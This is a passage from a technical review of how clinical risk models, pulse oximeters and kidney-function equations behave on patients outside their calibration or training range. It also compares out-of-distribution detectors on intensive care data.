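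Real patients may also be easier for a model than artificial ones. In *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, a model predicted a 95% risk of death for a MIMIC patient who died. The patient's mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) had fallen from 75 to 52 mmHg, their lungs were getting worse, and staff were giving noradrenaline. Such accompanying signs are missing when researchers change one value in a healthy patient's record. But this is a single example, chosen as an illustration, and a model in the same study that predicted discharge for eICU patients reacted only weakly to any input.

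Researchers can avoid some of the implausible cases by running the test in reverse. *Vital Trace* (2026) starts with patients who really were ill and moves their values towards normal, for example by raising a mean arterial pressure from below 65 mmHg to 75. The predicted risk should then fall. The altered value is common, and the original extreme value was recorded in a real patient.

The labels could come from a simulation instead of a rule. *Generating synthetic electronic health record data using agent-based models* (2026) describes a simulated emergency department, where patients stay longer if more of them arrive or fewer staff and beds are available. Under normal conditions, the median stay was 5.81 hours in the simulation and 5.85 hours in the real data. In simulated mass casualty incidents, models that predict stays of more than four hours missed an additional 1 to 5 long stays per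 100 visits. A simulation of deaths in intensive care would be much harder to build, because it would have to reliably model how failing organs affect one another and how patients respond to treatment.

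## Clinical formulas and models applied to patients unlike those they were built on

Artificial patients have no real outcomes, so the results of those tests depend on labels that somebody assigned. Two common medical tools, pulse oximeters and kidney-function equations, allow a better check. Each uses a simple formula that developers fitted to one group of people and doctors apply to others, and a direct measurement can show how far off the formula is. Both tools make larger errors outside their original group, but extrapolation explains only part of the increase.

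### Pulse oximeters below 70%

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually on a finger, that estimates oxygen saturation, the share of the haemoglobin in arterial blood that carries oxygen. It shines red and infrared light through the finger. Haemoglobin with oxygen absorbs the two colours in different proportions from haemoglobin without it. For each colour, the device divides the part of the signal that pulses with the heartbeat (AC) by the steady part (DC), then calculates the ratio

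R = (AC_red / DC_red) / (AC_infrared / DC_infrared)

A calibration curve turns R into a saturation. For example, the developers in *The Effect of Optical Crosstalk on Accuracy of Reflectance-Type Pulse Oximeter* tested 10 volunteers at 240 stable oxygen levels and fitted the quadratic

saturation = α + βR + γR²

The data for such curves come from healthy volunteers who breathe air with less and less oxygen. According to the review *Pulse Oximetry*, most commercial devices are calibrated mainly between about 70% and 100%. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends checking accuracy over the same range. In its 2025 draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, the agency proposes a study of at least 150 healthy adults who can tolerate low oxygen and recommends at least 3,000 pairs of oximeter readings and blood measurements spread over that range.

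Very low oxygen can make people lose consciousness, so researchers are reluctant to reduce volunteers' oxygen saturation very far, but it is possible under close supervision. In *Validity of pulse oximetry measures for heart rate and oxygen saturation*, Vikne, Kjeserud and colleagues (2025) took healthy volunteers down to 55%, with a doctor present and a catheter in an artery for blood samples.

The oximeters in their study can display any value from 1% to 100%, although the manufacturers specify their accuracy only from 70% up. A fitted curve returns a number for any ratio R, and small differences between curves grow below the calibrated range. Suppose one manufacturer uses the line 110 − 25R and another the curve 108.08 − 19R − 3R² (both invented). Between 70% and 100%, they differ by at most 1.1 percentage points, but when the line gives 55%, the curve gives 51.8%.

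Vikne and colleagues compared four medically approved oximeters with 304 blood samples from 17 people. The table gives each device's typical error (root mean square error) in percentage points and its average error (bias) in the lowest interval. A negative bias means the readings were too low.

| Device | Typical error, 85–100% | Typical error, 70–85% | Typical error, 55–70% | Bias, 55–70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
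| RAD-97 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 4.2 | −2.5 |
| PM100N | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.4 | +0.9 |
| M7500 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.6 | +2.5 |
| Nell1-SR | 2.6 | 4.7 | 6.6 | −5.0 |

Below 70%, none of the devices met the team's criterion of agreeing with the blood samples to within 6 points. The RAD-97 and the M7500 were nearly unbiased between 70% and 85% but erred in opposite directions below 70%. We would expect this if their curves fit the same range well and continue differently beyond it.

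But the errors had already increased within the calibrated range. For three of the four devices, the typical error rose about as much from the top interval to the middle one as from the middle one to the lowest. Only the M7500's error rose much more in the second step, by 1.7 points compared with 0.5 in the first. Leaving the calibrated range therefore cannot be the only reason for the larger errors. Part of the variation may also come from how the oximeter readings were compared with the blood samples, because drawing a sample took 3 to 15 seconds and the reading came from the start of that period.

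Consumer devices show a similar decline in accuracy. In *Performance of Wearable Pulse Oximetry During Controlled Hypoxia Induction*, the typical error of an Apple Watch Series 7 rose from 2.27 to 7.26 percentage points as saturation fell from 100% to 60%, while a Masimo fingertip device's error rose from 1.53 to 4.57. The researchers suggest that regulators extend the required tests below 70%, where accurate readings matter most for urgent treatment. Their sample was small and included no one with the darkest skin types.

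### Sick patients inside the calibrated range

Oximeters can also give wrong readings for very sick patients whose saturation is well above 70%. *Accuracy of Pulse Oximeters in Detecting Hypoxemia* summarises Wilson and colleagues' study of records from patients with septic shock. On average, the oximeter readings were 2.75 percentage points too high. Of the patients with a reading between 90% and 93%, half had a true saturation of 90% or less.

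This error matters in practice because doctors aim for readings in this region. One widely used protocol for patients on ventilators allows readings from 88% to 95%. The same paper cites another study in which the reading had to be as high as 94% to be a reliable cut-off for a true saturation of 90% or less.

A saturation of 90% is in the middle of the volunteers' range, so checking saturation alone would not flag these patients. But they differ from the volunteers because shock reduces blood flow to the fingers and weakens the pulse there, which FDA lists as a cause of inaccurate readings. The calibration curve uses only R, so it cannot correct for a weak pulse that distorts R. The draft guidance suggests testing for this with a machine that simulates weak pulses, but notes that such simulators may not reproduce every relevant factor and are unsuitable for evaluating the accuracy of saturation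 readings.

Some errors depend on a combination of conditions. Laboratory tests on healthy Black volunteers found smaller errors than later studies of Black patients in hospital. Weak blood flow may explain part of the gap, since dark skin combined with weak flow led to large errors even in healthy volunteers with low oxygen. A laboratory that includes people with dark skin but keeps everyone's hands warm would miss this. (Vikne and colleagues massaged cold hands and used knitted mittens.)

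A risk model that uses oximeter readings is affected by these errors too. If it was trained on ward patients with accurate readings, it will underestimate the danger for a patient in shock whose reading is 3 points too high, and nobody can find this error by examining the model alone.

### Kidney equations for people with healthy kidneys

Equations for estimating kidney function were developed in sick people and then applied to healthy ones. The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood per minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly requires giving the patient a tracer, such as iothalamate, and tracking how fast the kidneys remove it, so laboratories usually estimate GFR from blood creatinine, which rises as the kidneys fail.

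For years, most laboratories used the MDRD equation, which takes its name from the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease study. Its developers fitted it to people with kidney disease. With creatinine in mg/dL, it is

GFR = 175 × creatinine^(−1.154) × age^(−0.203) × 0.742 if female

(The original versions of this equation and its successor also have a factor for Black patients, left out here.)

*Using serum creatinine to estimate glomerular filtration rate* (2004) tested the equation on 320 patients being evaluated for chronic kidney disease and 580 healthy people who had offered to donate a kidney. The Mayo Clinic had measured everyone's glomerular filtration rate (GFR) directly. The equation underestimated GFR by 6.2% in the patients and 29% in the healthy group.

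Another result suggests that this underestimate comes mostly from a difference between healthy people and patients, rather than from extrapolation. At the same creatinine, age and sex, healthy people had a GFR 26% higher than that of the patients. Apart from race, the equation uses only these inputs, so it must give the same estimate to a healthy person and a patient with the same values. If it gives patients 93.8% of their true GFR, it will give healthy people about 93.8/1.26, or 74%, of theirs. On this rough calculation, the difference between the groups accounts for an underestimate of about 26%, most of the 29% that the researchers found.

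Muscle loss is a plausible reason, since most creatinine comes from muscle and the equation has no input for muscle mass. A patient who has lost muscle produces less creatinine, so a given blood level indicates worse kidney function than in a healthy person. But the 26% is an uncertain measure of this difference, because the comparison relies on a fitted formula where few patients and healthy people have the same creatinine level.

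### What CKD-EPI changed

In 2009, a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration introduced the CKD-EPI equation. As the review *Kidney function estimation equations* explains, the group used more varied data, including healthy people, and let the exponent of creatinine change at a threshold that depends on sex. The data came from 8,254 people in ten studies, about an eighth of them kidney donors, with measured GFRs from 2 to 190. For men, the equation is

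GFR = 141 × (creatinine/0.9)^(−0.411) × 0.993^age, if creatinine is at most 0.9

GFR = 141 × (creatinine/0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age, if creatinine is above 0.9

The table applies both equations to a 50-year-old man.

| Creatinine (mg/dL) | MDRD estimate | CKD-EPI estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 119 | 110 |
| 0.9 | 89 | 99 |
| 1.3 | 58 | 64 |
| 2.0 | 36 | 38 |
| 4.0 | 16 | 16 |

The equations give similar estimates for severe kidney disease, which the MDRD data covered. At a creatinine of 1.3, their estimates for the man fall on opposite sides of 60, the GFR threshold doctors use for chronic kidney disease. As creatinine falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the MDRD estimate rises by 34% and the CKD-EPI estimate by only 11%. The older MDRD equation extended the steep relationship seen in patients with kidney disease to a range where creatinine is a much weaker indicator of kidney function.

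The group then tested both equations on 3,896 people from 16 other studies. Among people with an estimated GFR of at least 60, MDRD underestimated GFR by a median of 10.6 mL/min and CKD-EPI by 3.5. Among those below 60, the median underestimates were 3.4 and 2.1. When applied to a survey of US adults, CKD-EPI lowered the estimated share with chronic kidney disease from 13.1% to 11.5%, or about 3 million fewer people.

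The correction did not improve the AUROC. Both equations scored 0.95 for detecting a measured GFR below 90 and 0.98 for detecting one below 15. They ranked people about equally well, and the improvement was in how close the estimates were to the measured values, so a hospital that compared the equations only by AUROC would have seen no reason to switch.

CKD-EPI did not improve on MDRD in every test among people with healthy kidneys. *The Chronic Kidney Disease-Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) equation does not improve the underestimation*, a study of people with diabetes, found that when measured GFR was above 90, CKD-EPI underestimated it by an average of 12.4 and MDRD by 11.0. For the 21 people above 120, the average underestimate was 23.1 with CKD-EPI and 16.0 with MDRD.

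However, these researchers grouped people by measured GFR, so the forecaster's dilemma applies again. Even the best possible equation would underestimate the highest measurements on average. The diabetes results therefore don't show how much of the underestimate a better equation could remove, though they do suggest that CKD-EPI has no advantage over MDRD in this group. In the 16 validation studies, the CKD-EPI researchers avoided this problem by grouping people by *estimated* GFR.

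### A condition that no training patient had

Sometimes a new patient has a condition that is missing from the training data. In *Constructing training set using distance between learnt graphical models of time series*, Chakrabarty, Wang and colleagues (2023) faced this problem when predicting veno-occlusive disease (VOD), an often fatal narrowing of the veins that can follow a bone marrow transplant. They had data on only 25 past patients, none of whom had suffered a thromboembolism (a blood clot that travels and blocks a vessel) before the transplant, as one of the new patients, P-1, had.

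The team first gave each past patient a severity score. They tracked 11 measurements, such as blood pressure and body weight, from about 8 days before the transplant to at most 18 days after, and worked out how the measurements varied together. The score depends on how much this pattern differs from that of a reference patient, whose score they set to 1. Among the 25, the patients who had developed VOD were exactly those with a score above 0.11.

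For a new patient, the score has to come from 30 variables that doctors know before the transplant. A Gaussian process usually predicts an outcome from features, but here the team used one to describe the features that go with each score. They then searched for the scores that best explained the new patient's features:

probability of a score ∝ probability of the features given that score × prior probability of the score

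The prior is what the team believed about the score before they looked at the features. The doctors were moderately confident that a past thromboembolism makes VOD more likely, so for P-1 the team used a bell curve centred on a fairly high score. They tried centres from 0.5 to 1.15 and standard deviations from 0.3 to 0.5. With all these priors, P-1's score was about 1.55, far above the threshold, with a 95% interval from 1.543 to 1.562.

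The result hardly depended on what the doctors believed, although Chakrabarty and colleagues present it as successful extrapolation. The answer was the same even with a prior centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, under which a score of 1.55 is 3.5 standard deviations above the centre. Thromboembolism is also missing from the 30 variables in the published ranking, so it could probably affect the score only through the prior. If so, the score must mostly reflect P-1's other features. It also equals the highest score among the 25 past patients, so the model placed P-1 at the top of the range of past scores, not beyond it.

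Nobody had data on how much a past thromboembolism raises the score. The interval is only about 0.02 wide, which is too narrow to include that uncertainty.

P-1's outcome also cannot show whether the prediction was right. The patient died early, and the paper's text describes the VOD status as inconclusive, while its results table lists P-1 as having developed the disease. The case does show why outside knowledge was necessary, because no calculation on the 25 records could have estimated the effect of a condition absent from all of them.

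### From less severe to more severe patients

Researchers can imitate a ward model's move to intensive care by training it on less severely ill patients and testing it on sicker ones. Ulmer and colleagues came close to this when they held emergency and urgent admissions out of the MIMIC-III training data and found a lower AUROC for those patients.

AUROC measures only *discrimination*, how well a model ranks patients by risk. Discrimination can improve while calibration gets worse. Suppose the hospital in the lactate example applies its straight line to intensive care patients whose lactates are spread evenly from 4 to 8 mmol/L, and the true risk still follows the same curve.

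| Patients | AUROC of the line | Average predicted risk | Share who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward, lactate 0.5 to 4 | 0.64 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Intensive care, lactate 4 to 8 | 0.82 | 17% | 45% |

The AUROC rises because the intensive care patients' risks vary more, which makes the patients easier to rank. Readers who saw only the AUROC would conclude that the model works better in intensive care, although it predicts fewer than half of the deaths.

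AUROC can also drop without any error in the model. If the intensive care unit admitted only patients with a lactate between 7 and 8, even a model that predicted each patient's true risk exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.62. These patients are all at high risk, and their outcomes depend largely on factors other than lactate.

### Why a worse result does not prove extrapolation

A ward and an intensive care unit differ in more than the severity of their patients. Let f(x) be the predicted risk for a patient with features x, and let r_W(x) and r_I(x) be the true risks of such a patient on the ward and in intensive care. The model's error in intensive care is then

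f(x) − r_I(x) = [f(x) − r_W(x)] + [r_W(x) − r_I(x)]

The first bracket is the error from extrapolating, or continuing, the ward's risk curve. The second is the difference in risk between the two places for the same features, which would remain even if the model matched the ward's curve perfectly.

Such a difference can have several causes. Intensive care can lower a patient's risk through treatments that the ward does not offer. Patients with the same recorded features may also differ in unrecorded ways, as the healthy people and kidney patients did. A diagnosis code can cover milder cases in one unit than in another, and one unit may count deaths only up to discharge. Measurements also vary, so the CKD-EPI group had to convert the creatinine values from all its studies to one laboratory's method before pooling them.

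A difference in overall death rates between the original patients and the new ones can be a sign of a problem with the model, but one group may just be sicker. If the patients' features already account for the higher risk, a correct model needs no adjustment. The difference is a problem for the model only if patients with the same features die at different rates.

Where ward and intensive care patients have the same feature values, analysts can estimate the second bracket by comparing the two groups' outcomes. The Mayo Clinic comparison did this for kidneys and found a 26% difference. But if a patient's features never occur on the ward, nobody can observe r_W(x). Analysts can then measure only the total error, and to split it into its two parts they have to assume something, for example that the difference between the units stays constant as patients get sicker.

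### A comparison that would isolate extrapolation

A better test would use patients from one hospital and one period, with the same laboratory, outcome definition and treatment rules. Analysts would measure each patient's distance from the less severe cases in the training data, then plot the model's error against that distance. The oximeter study by Vikne and colleagues is close to this design because it compares the same people, devices and blood tests above and below 70%.

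For risk models, the error in the plot should be the gap between predicted and observed death rates in each band of distance. Average loss would be misleading because it depends on how predictable the outcome is. Even a perfect model has a higher loss for patients with a 50% risk than for patients with a 2% risk, so the loss could grow with distance even if the predicted risks were correct.

Even such a plot cannot rule out that any model might do badly on the sickest patients in a hospital, because they receive the most treatment and have the least reliable readings. To check this, analysts could train a second model of the same type on an equally large sample that includes very sick patients, then test both models on the same new patients, so that treatment, coding and measurement are identical for both. If only the model trained without very sick patients did badly, the missing records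 would be the cause. If both did equally badly, the cause would be something else, such as a missing feature or a formula that cannot fit a curved relationship.

The same control would clarify the result for emergency admissions, because excluding them also left the models with far fewer stays for training. A model trained on a random 13% of all stays would have had equally few, so any gap between its accuracy and theirs would come from the absence of emergency patients.

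The number of very sick patients limits how small an error this test can detect. About 20 patients would be enough to expose the straight line's 61-point error at a lactate of 8. To detect an error of 5 percentage points at a true risk of 20%, a hospital would need about 250 patients in that band of distance, and more to compare two models reliably. Very high sodium results made up 0.14% of tests in Bangkok, and at that rate a hospital would need roughly 180,000 tests to collect 250 of them.

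## Detecting a patient outside the training data

A hospital with too few very sick patients to measure its model's error on them can still compare each new patient with the training data before showing a predicted risk. This is called *out-of-distribution (OOD) detection*. A detector gives each patient a score that is higher the more they differ from the training data, and the hospital flags patients whose score is above a threshold. The detector does not need outcomes from unfamiliar patients, but without those outcomes the hospital cannot determine whether the model's predictions for them are wrong.

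### What each detector measures

The simplest detector compares each measurement with its training range. It would flag the woman in septic shock, because her lactate is 8 mmol/L and the highest value in the training records is 4. False alarms are rare. If a new patient comes from the same population as 7,000 past patients, the chance that a given measurement falls outside the recorded range is at most 2 in 7,001. With 100 measurements, the detector would flag at most 2.9% of such patients.

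However, a single typing error in the training data can widen the range that a check accepts. For instance, a range check based on the cancer registry that Pias and colleagues used would accept a tumour of 986 mm. Range checks also miss hidden extrapolation, as with the man on a beta blocker whose blood pressure and heart rate are each common.

The *Mahalanobis distance* can detect unusual combinations. It measures how far a patient x is from the average patient μ and uses the covariance matrix Σ to account for how the features vary together:

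D = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

For two features in standard deviations from their means, a and b, with correlation r, this becomes

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose the correlation is 0.9, so that patients with a high value of one feature nearly always have a high value of the other. For a patient at (2, 2), D² is (4 − 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 4.2, and the distance is 2.1. For a patient at (2, −2), D² is (4 + 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 80, and the distance is 8.9. Both patients are two standard deviations from the mean on each feature. But if the data follow a bell curve, about 12% of patients have a distance greater than the first patient's, and practically none have a distance greater than the second's.

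The variance of a linear regression prediction depends on the same distance, D. With *n* training patients, it is σ²·[1/n + D²/(n − 1)], where σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcome.

The Mahalanobis distance works best when the patients form a single cluster around the average. In the earlier example of young accident victims and elderly patients with pneumonia, a middle-aged patient with exactly the average values has a distance of zero, which indicates the most typical patient possible, even though no past patient was similar.

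The distance can also miss one extreme value among many ordinary ones. With 100 independent features that follow bell curves, the average D² is 100. A patient with one value five standard deviations from the mean and ordinary values elsewhere has a D² of about 124, which about 5% of ordinary patients exceed. A range check would almost certainly flag this patient.

A nearest-neighbour detector measures how far a new patient is from, for example, the tenth closest training patient. It can detect a patient in the gap between the accident victims and the pneumonia patients, but its result depends on how developers scale the features, and irrelevant features can outweigh relevant ones. A variant called the *local outlier factor* compares the density of patients around the new patient with the density around that patient's neighbours. Where patients are evenly sparse, it gives an ordinary score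 even though the model had few cases to learn from there.

Density models estimate how probable a patient's combination of values is. A *normalizing flow*, for example, is a neural network that converts the training data into a bell curve through reversible steps, then calculates the density from the result. It can follow curved patterns and gaps but needs many training patients to do so.

An autoencoder's score is the error it makes when it rebuilds a patient's features. The simplest autoencoder uses only weighted sums. If it compresses the two correlated features to one number, that number gives the patient's position along the diagonal where both features are equal. The table compares its error with the other scores when both features range from −3.5 to 3.5 in the training data.

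| Patient | Range check | Mahalanobis distance | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | No flag | 2.1 | 0 |
| (2, −2) | No flag | 8.9 | 2.8 |
| (5, 5) | Flag | 5.1 | 0 |

The autoencoder rebuilds the patient at (5, 5) perfectly because the patient follows the usual pattern, only further out. Very sick patients often look like this, with several related measurements extreme at once. An autoencoder with curved activations may rebuild such a patient less well, but it isn't guaranteed to.

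All these detectors need the original measurements. In the step-by-step example of the woman in shock, the software clipped her lactate to 5 and filled in a normal blood pH before the model received her record. That model's training records came from intensive care, where many patients have a lactate of 5 or more, so a detector given the processed record would flag neither value.

### Tests on intensive care patients

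Ulmer and colleagues (2020) found that a classifier's own uncertainty was a poor way to detect patients outside its training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (2021), Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues gave guidelines for choosing a better detector. They recommend testing detectors on patients whom the developers excluded from the training data, since a hospital already has their records. Such tests should include patients who are of an excluded age, are under a different treatment or have a new disease.

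Researchers tested this kind of detection at a university hospital in Amsterdam, where the training data described patients on their last day in intensive care. A normalizing flow separated these patients almost perfectly from those who were still four or five days from discharge. Its AUROC was above 0.90 for patients with COVID-19, compared with just over 0.70 for an autoencoder. The flow's AUROC reached 0.98 for patients on drugs that support blood pressure or the heart.

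The guidelines also warn about rare outcomes. Only 4.9% of the Amsterdam patients died or returned to intensive care within a week. A detector trained on few such patients may flag new ones as unfamiliar, even though they are the patients the risk model is supposed to identify.

*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) compared 24 detectors on 54,826 patients from eICU and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV. Seven detectors modelled the patient data directly. The other 17 used the outputs or internal activations of a neural network, such as a ResNet, that predicts death.

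For *far* outliers, the team trained on one data set and used patients from the other as outliers. For *near* outliers, they split a single data set, for instance by treating patients over 70 as familiar and everyone else as outliers. They also multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100 or 1,000, as Ulmer and colleagues had done. The table gives AUROCs for telling outliers from familiar patients. The training patients came from MIMIC-IV in every column except the first, and specifically from its cardiovascular unit in the third.

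| Detector | MIMIC-IV patients, trained on eICU | eICU patients, trained on MIMIC-IV | Patients from other units | Patients aged 70 or under | One feature × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Normalizing flow | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Mahalanobis distance inside a ResNet | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
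| Nearest neighbours inside a ResNet | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Confidence of an ordinary network | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that detecting far outliers is almost solved, while near outliers remain difficult. The far-outlier test may be easier than it looks, because two data sets can differ in how hospitals record their patients as well as in the patients themselves. Some of the near outliers may hardly be outliers at all. A 69-year-old can have the same blood values as a 71-year-old, so a detector that doesn't use age can't distinguish them, although age alone would identify every outlier in that age-based test.

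The flow was the best detector in Amsterdam, but on patients from other MIMIC-IV units it did worse than chance. A hospital therefore cannot rely on a published ranking and has to test detectors on its own records.

A year later, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2024), in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations*, made use of the mechanism behind false confidence. A network becomes nearly certain about an extreme input because some activations in its last hidden layer become very large. The team sets a threshold τ slightly above the 99.9th percentile of these activations in familiar patients, then adds a term to the detector's score:

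new score = old score + λ·‖max(activations − τ, 0)‖

The term is close to zero for familiar patients and grows with extreme activations. When the team altered single features in five tabular data sets, the term improved the AUROC of a confidence-based detector by an average of 45.6%. But it adds nothing for unfamiliar patients who cause no extreme activations, so the detector can still miss them.

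### Newer detectors

Developers can also build a measure of distance from the training data into the risk model itself. Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* using a *spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process* (SNGP). An SNGP restricts the network's layers so that they roughly preserve the distances between patients, then applies a Gaussian process with a local kernel. Its uncertainty should therefore grow as a patient gets further from the training data.

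The team compared the SNGP with an ensemble of eight transformers on the 48-hour mortality task from MIMIC-III. Both predicted death about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.86. To create unfamiliar patients, the team replaced some or all entries in a patient's record with entries from other patients. Each entry was realistic, but the combination could be new, as in hidden extrapolation. The SNGP missed 22.3% of the altered patients and the ensemble missed 33.7%.

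Both detectors used a threshold that also flagged 30% of ordinary test patients, far too many for a busy ward. Some of the missed patients had few altered entries, so they may still have been fairly typical. Lindenmeyer and colleagues add that parts of the transformer do not preserve distances, which may have weakened the SNGP. They also say that their altered patients may combine conditions that never occur together.

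A detector can also give more weight to the features that matter for the prediction. A patient's unusual height matters little if height hardly affects the risk. Lu and Ishwaran (2026), in *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority*, train a random forest to predict the outcome and use its rules to select the important features. They then use the same rules to find the training patients most comparable to the new one. The new patient's score is the average distance to these patients, measured only on the selected features.

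Lu and Ishwaran tested this method on 61 data sets with three kinds of artificial outlier. General detectors, such as the local outlier factor and the Mahalanobis distance, did best when more cases had values in the tails of the training range. The new method did best on the other two kinds, unfamiliar combinations and values outside the range. However, Lu and Ishwaran altered only features that were important for the prediction, which favours a detector that concentrates on those features.

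The ordinary Mahalanobis distance cannot be calculated for genetic data with far more features than patients, because the covariance matrix has no inverse. One such data set had 78 patients and 475 features.

They also point out a flaw in many detection tests, which is that researchers often shift a value and label the result an outlier even if it is still within the training range. In one of their simulations, every feature was spread evenly between 0 and 1. If we shift two such features by a quarter of a standard deviation each, only about 14% of the cases leave the range. A detector would be right not to flag the other 86%, but a test that labels every shifted case an outlier would count them as misses.

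### Why unfamiliar does not mean wrong

A model can predict accurately for an unfamiliar patient if the trend it learned happens to hold for that patient, as happened with most of the mortality models that Ulmer and colleagues transferred between MIMIC-III and eICU.

A prediction can also be wrong for a patient who resembles the training data. If a hospital introduces a better treatment, patients with the same measurements as before will die less often. Lu and Ishwaran note that a detector cannot identify such a change because it uses only the features.

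*ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (Dam, de Bruin and colleagues, 2025) examined how closely unfamiliarity and error are related in practice. The study used the records of 44,837 patients from three Dutch hospitals (Amsterdam UMC, OLVG and Maasstad). Boosted trees predicted whether a patient would die or return to intensive care within seven days of leaving it, and an autoencoder scored how unfamiliar each patient was. Several hospitals already use Pacmed's commercial version of the model. Dam worked part-time at the company, and Amsterdam UMC is entitled to royalties from it.

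The most relevant test applied a model trained on OLVG and Maasstad patients to those at Amsterdam UMC. Its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.77 for Amsterdam's own model. The outside model's performance stayed roughly stable over most of the range of autoencoder scores, whereas it should have fallen as the score rose if unfamiliarity caused its errors. Amsterdam's own model did decline, even though the autoencoder measured unfamiliarity relative to the other two hospitals. When the team excluded heart surgery patients, all the models performed about equally well across the scores.

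Patients above the 99th percentile of the scores were the only group on which every model did worse. If that means 1% of the roughly 3,000 Amsterdam patients in each test set, the group is about 30 people. At the average rate, only two of them would have died or returned, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

The comparison also relied on AUROC, which does not measure whether predicted risks are too high or too low. Among heart surgery patients in Amsterdam, 2.2% died or returned to intensive care. The model from Maasstad, which performs no heart surgery, predicted an average of 6.0%. The OLVG model was further off, at 8.5%, even though it had learned from many heart surgery patients, who make up about half of OLVG's patients. Dam and colleagues suggest that differences in surgical technique and discharge rules may explain part of the gap between the hospitals. An autoencoder would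 not necessarily detect those differences.

### How many alarms are correct

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if few patients are outside the training data. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 10,000 patients are outside the training data, and the detector has a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of them) and a specificity of 95% (it leaves 95% of the other patients unflagged). It flags 90 of the 100 patients outside the data and 495 of the other 9,900, so 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct.

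Raising the sensitivity to 100% would increase the share of correct flags only to 17%. At the original sensitivity, half of the flags would be correct only if the specificity were 99.1%. If the model's predictions are badly wrong for only half of the outsiders, just 8% of the original 585 flags are for patients with badly wrong predictions.

Most detectors do not reach 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity on near outliers. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, those figures correspond to an AUROC of about 0.98. The best detector in the 2023 benchmark had an AUROC of 0.80 for patients from other units. At the same specificity, a detector with that AUROC finds only about a third of the outsiders, and if 1% of patients are outsiders, 6% of its flags are correct. With the threshold that Lindenmeyer and colleagues used, about 2.5% of the SNGP's flags would be correct if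 1% of patients were like the altered patients in their study.

The share of correct flags can be much higher in a published test than in routine use, because researchers choose how many cases from outside the training data to include. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* describes a system that found 91.9% of the unsuitable microscope slides, and 90% of its flags were correct. If half of the slides in that test were unsuitable, only 8% of the system's flags would be correct in a laboratory where 1% of slides are unsuitable.

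### Published ranges and withheld scores

Range checks are only possible if developers publish the ranges. *External validation of multivariable prediction models* (Collins, de Groot and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 78 articles from 2010 that tested 120 medical prediction models on new data. The developers had reported the ranges of continuous predictors for only 10 of the models. Many papers give a mean and a standard deviation instead, but a doctor can't tell from these whether the data included anyone like a particular patient. For example, a study with a mean age of 60 and a standard deviation of 10 may or may not have included 85-year-olds.

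TRIPOD+AI (2024) has since updated the reporting guidance for such models, and Dam and colleagues followed it, so newer papers may do better. The FDA's draft guidance for pulse oximeters specifies a range for accuracy studies, but a device can still show numbers outside a stated range, as the oximeters that Vikne and colleagues tested do below 70%.

Developers can instead make the software reject such cases. *Predictive modeling of significance thresholding in activation likelihood estimation meta-analysis* describes a model for combining brain-imaging studies that was accurate on all new data except one real data set. Some experiments in that set reported far more active brain locations than any in the training data. The researchers then used the known training ranges to limit the model to analyses with 10 to 150 experiments and at most 300 subjects in each.

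In the alarm example, a hospital that withheld every flagged score would leave 495 ordinary patients without a useful prediction. It could instead withhold the score only when an important measurement is outside its training range, and show the score with a warning when a less reliable detector flags the patient.

Lindenmeyer and colleagues argue that when a prediction has no evidence behind it, clinicians should ignore it, or the software should mark it as uncertain or not show it. They make an exception for data uncertainty. For example, a 50% risk based on thousands of similar patients is still useful to a doctor, so the software should not withhold it.

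When the software withholds a score, the doctor needs to know why. Zadorozhny and colleagues recommend showing which features make a patient unusual. For the woman in septic shock, the screen could show that her lactate is 8.0 and that the highest value in the training records is 4.0. The doctor can then check for a typing error, order another test or assess her without the model. For the man on a beta blocker, the screen could show that his blood pressure and heart rate are each common but that no past patient had both.

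The screen should also make clear that a missing score does not mean low risk. If the ward's software sorted patients by predicted risk and put those without a score at the bottom, the woman with a lactate of 8 would be last on the list.

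## Ways to make predictions outside the range more reliable

To give the woman with a lactate of 8 mmol/L a score it can use, a hospital has to improve the prediction. Its ward records alone aren't enough, because curves that fit them equally well give her very different risks. Without new records, every remedy adds an assumption about what happens beyond the data and works only if that assumption is roughly true. Rocha and colleagues argue that the known repairs for neural networks likewise depend on a person building the right structure into the network in advance.

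### Choosing the features

Developers can add an assumption by transforming the features before training. In the lactate example, the true log-odds are −4 + 0.1x². A regression on x² instead of x recovers this formula and predicts the true 92% at a lactate of 8 mmol/L. The table compares regressions using four choices of feature, each fitted to the true log-odds at lactate levels between 0.5 and 4 mmol/L.

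| Feature | Risk at 4 (end of the training range) | Risk at 6 | Risk at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of x | 5.5% | 7.3% | 9.0% |
| x | 6.9% | 15% | 31% |
| x² (correct) | 8.3% | 40% | 92% |
| x³ | 9.6% | 83% | 99.99% |

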